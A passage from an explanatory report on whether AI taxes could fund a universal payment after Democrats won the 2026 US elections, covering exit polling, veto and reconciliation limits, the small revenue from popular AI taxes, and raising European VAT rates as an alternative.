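How much AI mattered to voters is unclear. Gage cites an NBC exit poll in which 56 percent of respondents called AI and data centers a crucial or major factor in their vote. Hashim thinks AI decided few votes outside some local races, which seems more likely given how broad the Democratic win was.

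Democrats take control of both houses of Congress in January 2027, but a tax would still need President Trump's signature or a veto override, which takes 67 senators and 290 representatives. Hashim's highest estimates of Democratic seats on the morning after the election were 56 and 261. The Senate can pass tax bills by simple majority through reconciliation, the process used for the 2021 child payments. Reconciliation discourages permanent promises, because its rules block measures that would add to deficits in later decades. Hashim expects a safety law first, requiring tests of the most powerful models, and does not list a tax among the likely bills. Irwin, Hashim and Ford (2026), in *Will Democrats splinter on AI?*, expect the new majority to divide over AI because it includes many kinds of Democrats with little agreement on policy.

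The popular taxes are also too small to fund a universal payment. Even the 10 percent tax on all AI spending considered earlier would cover less than 3 percent of the cost of paying every resident $15,000. The taxes that could raise trillions are less popular. Bloomberg Government reports that a new consumption tax would be unpopular in the United States, and Lockwood acknowledges that exemptions to make one progressive also lack political support. Douglas Holtz-Eakin of the American Action Forum says Congress won't raise taxes on capital gains.

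Pasquale Tridico, a member of the European Parliament, called in 2024 for taxing AI across Europe but admitted he did not know how. European governments already have VATs with standard rates of around 20 percent, however, so they could raise money for payments by increasing those rates, without first persuading voters to accept a new kind of tax.
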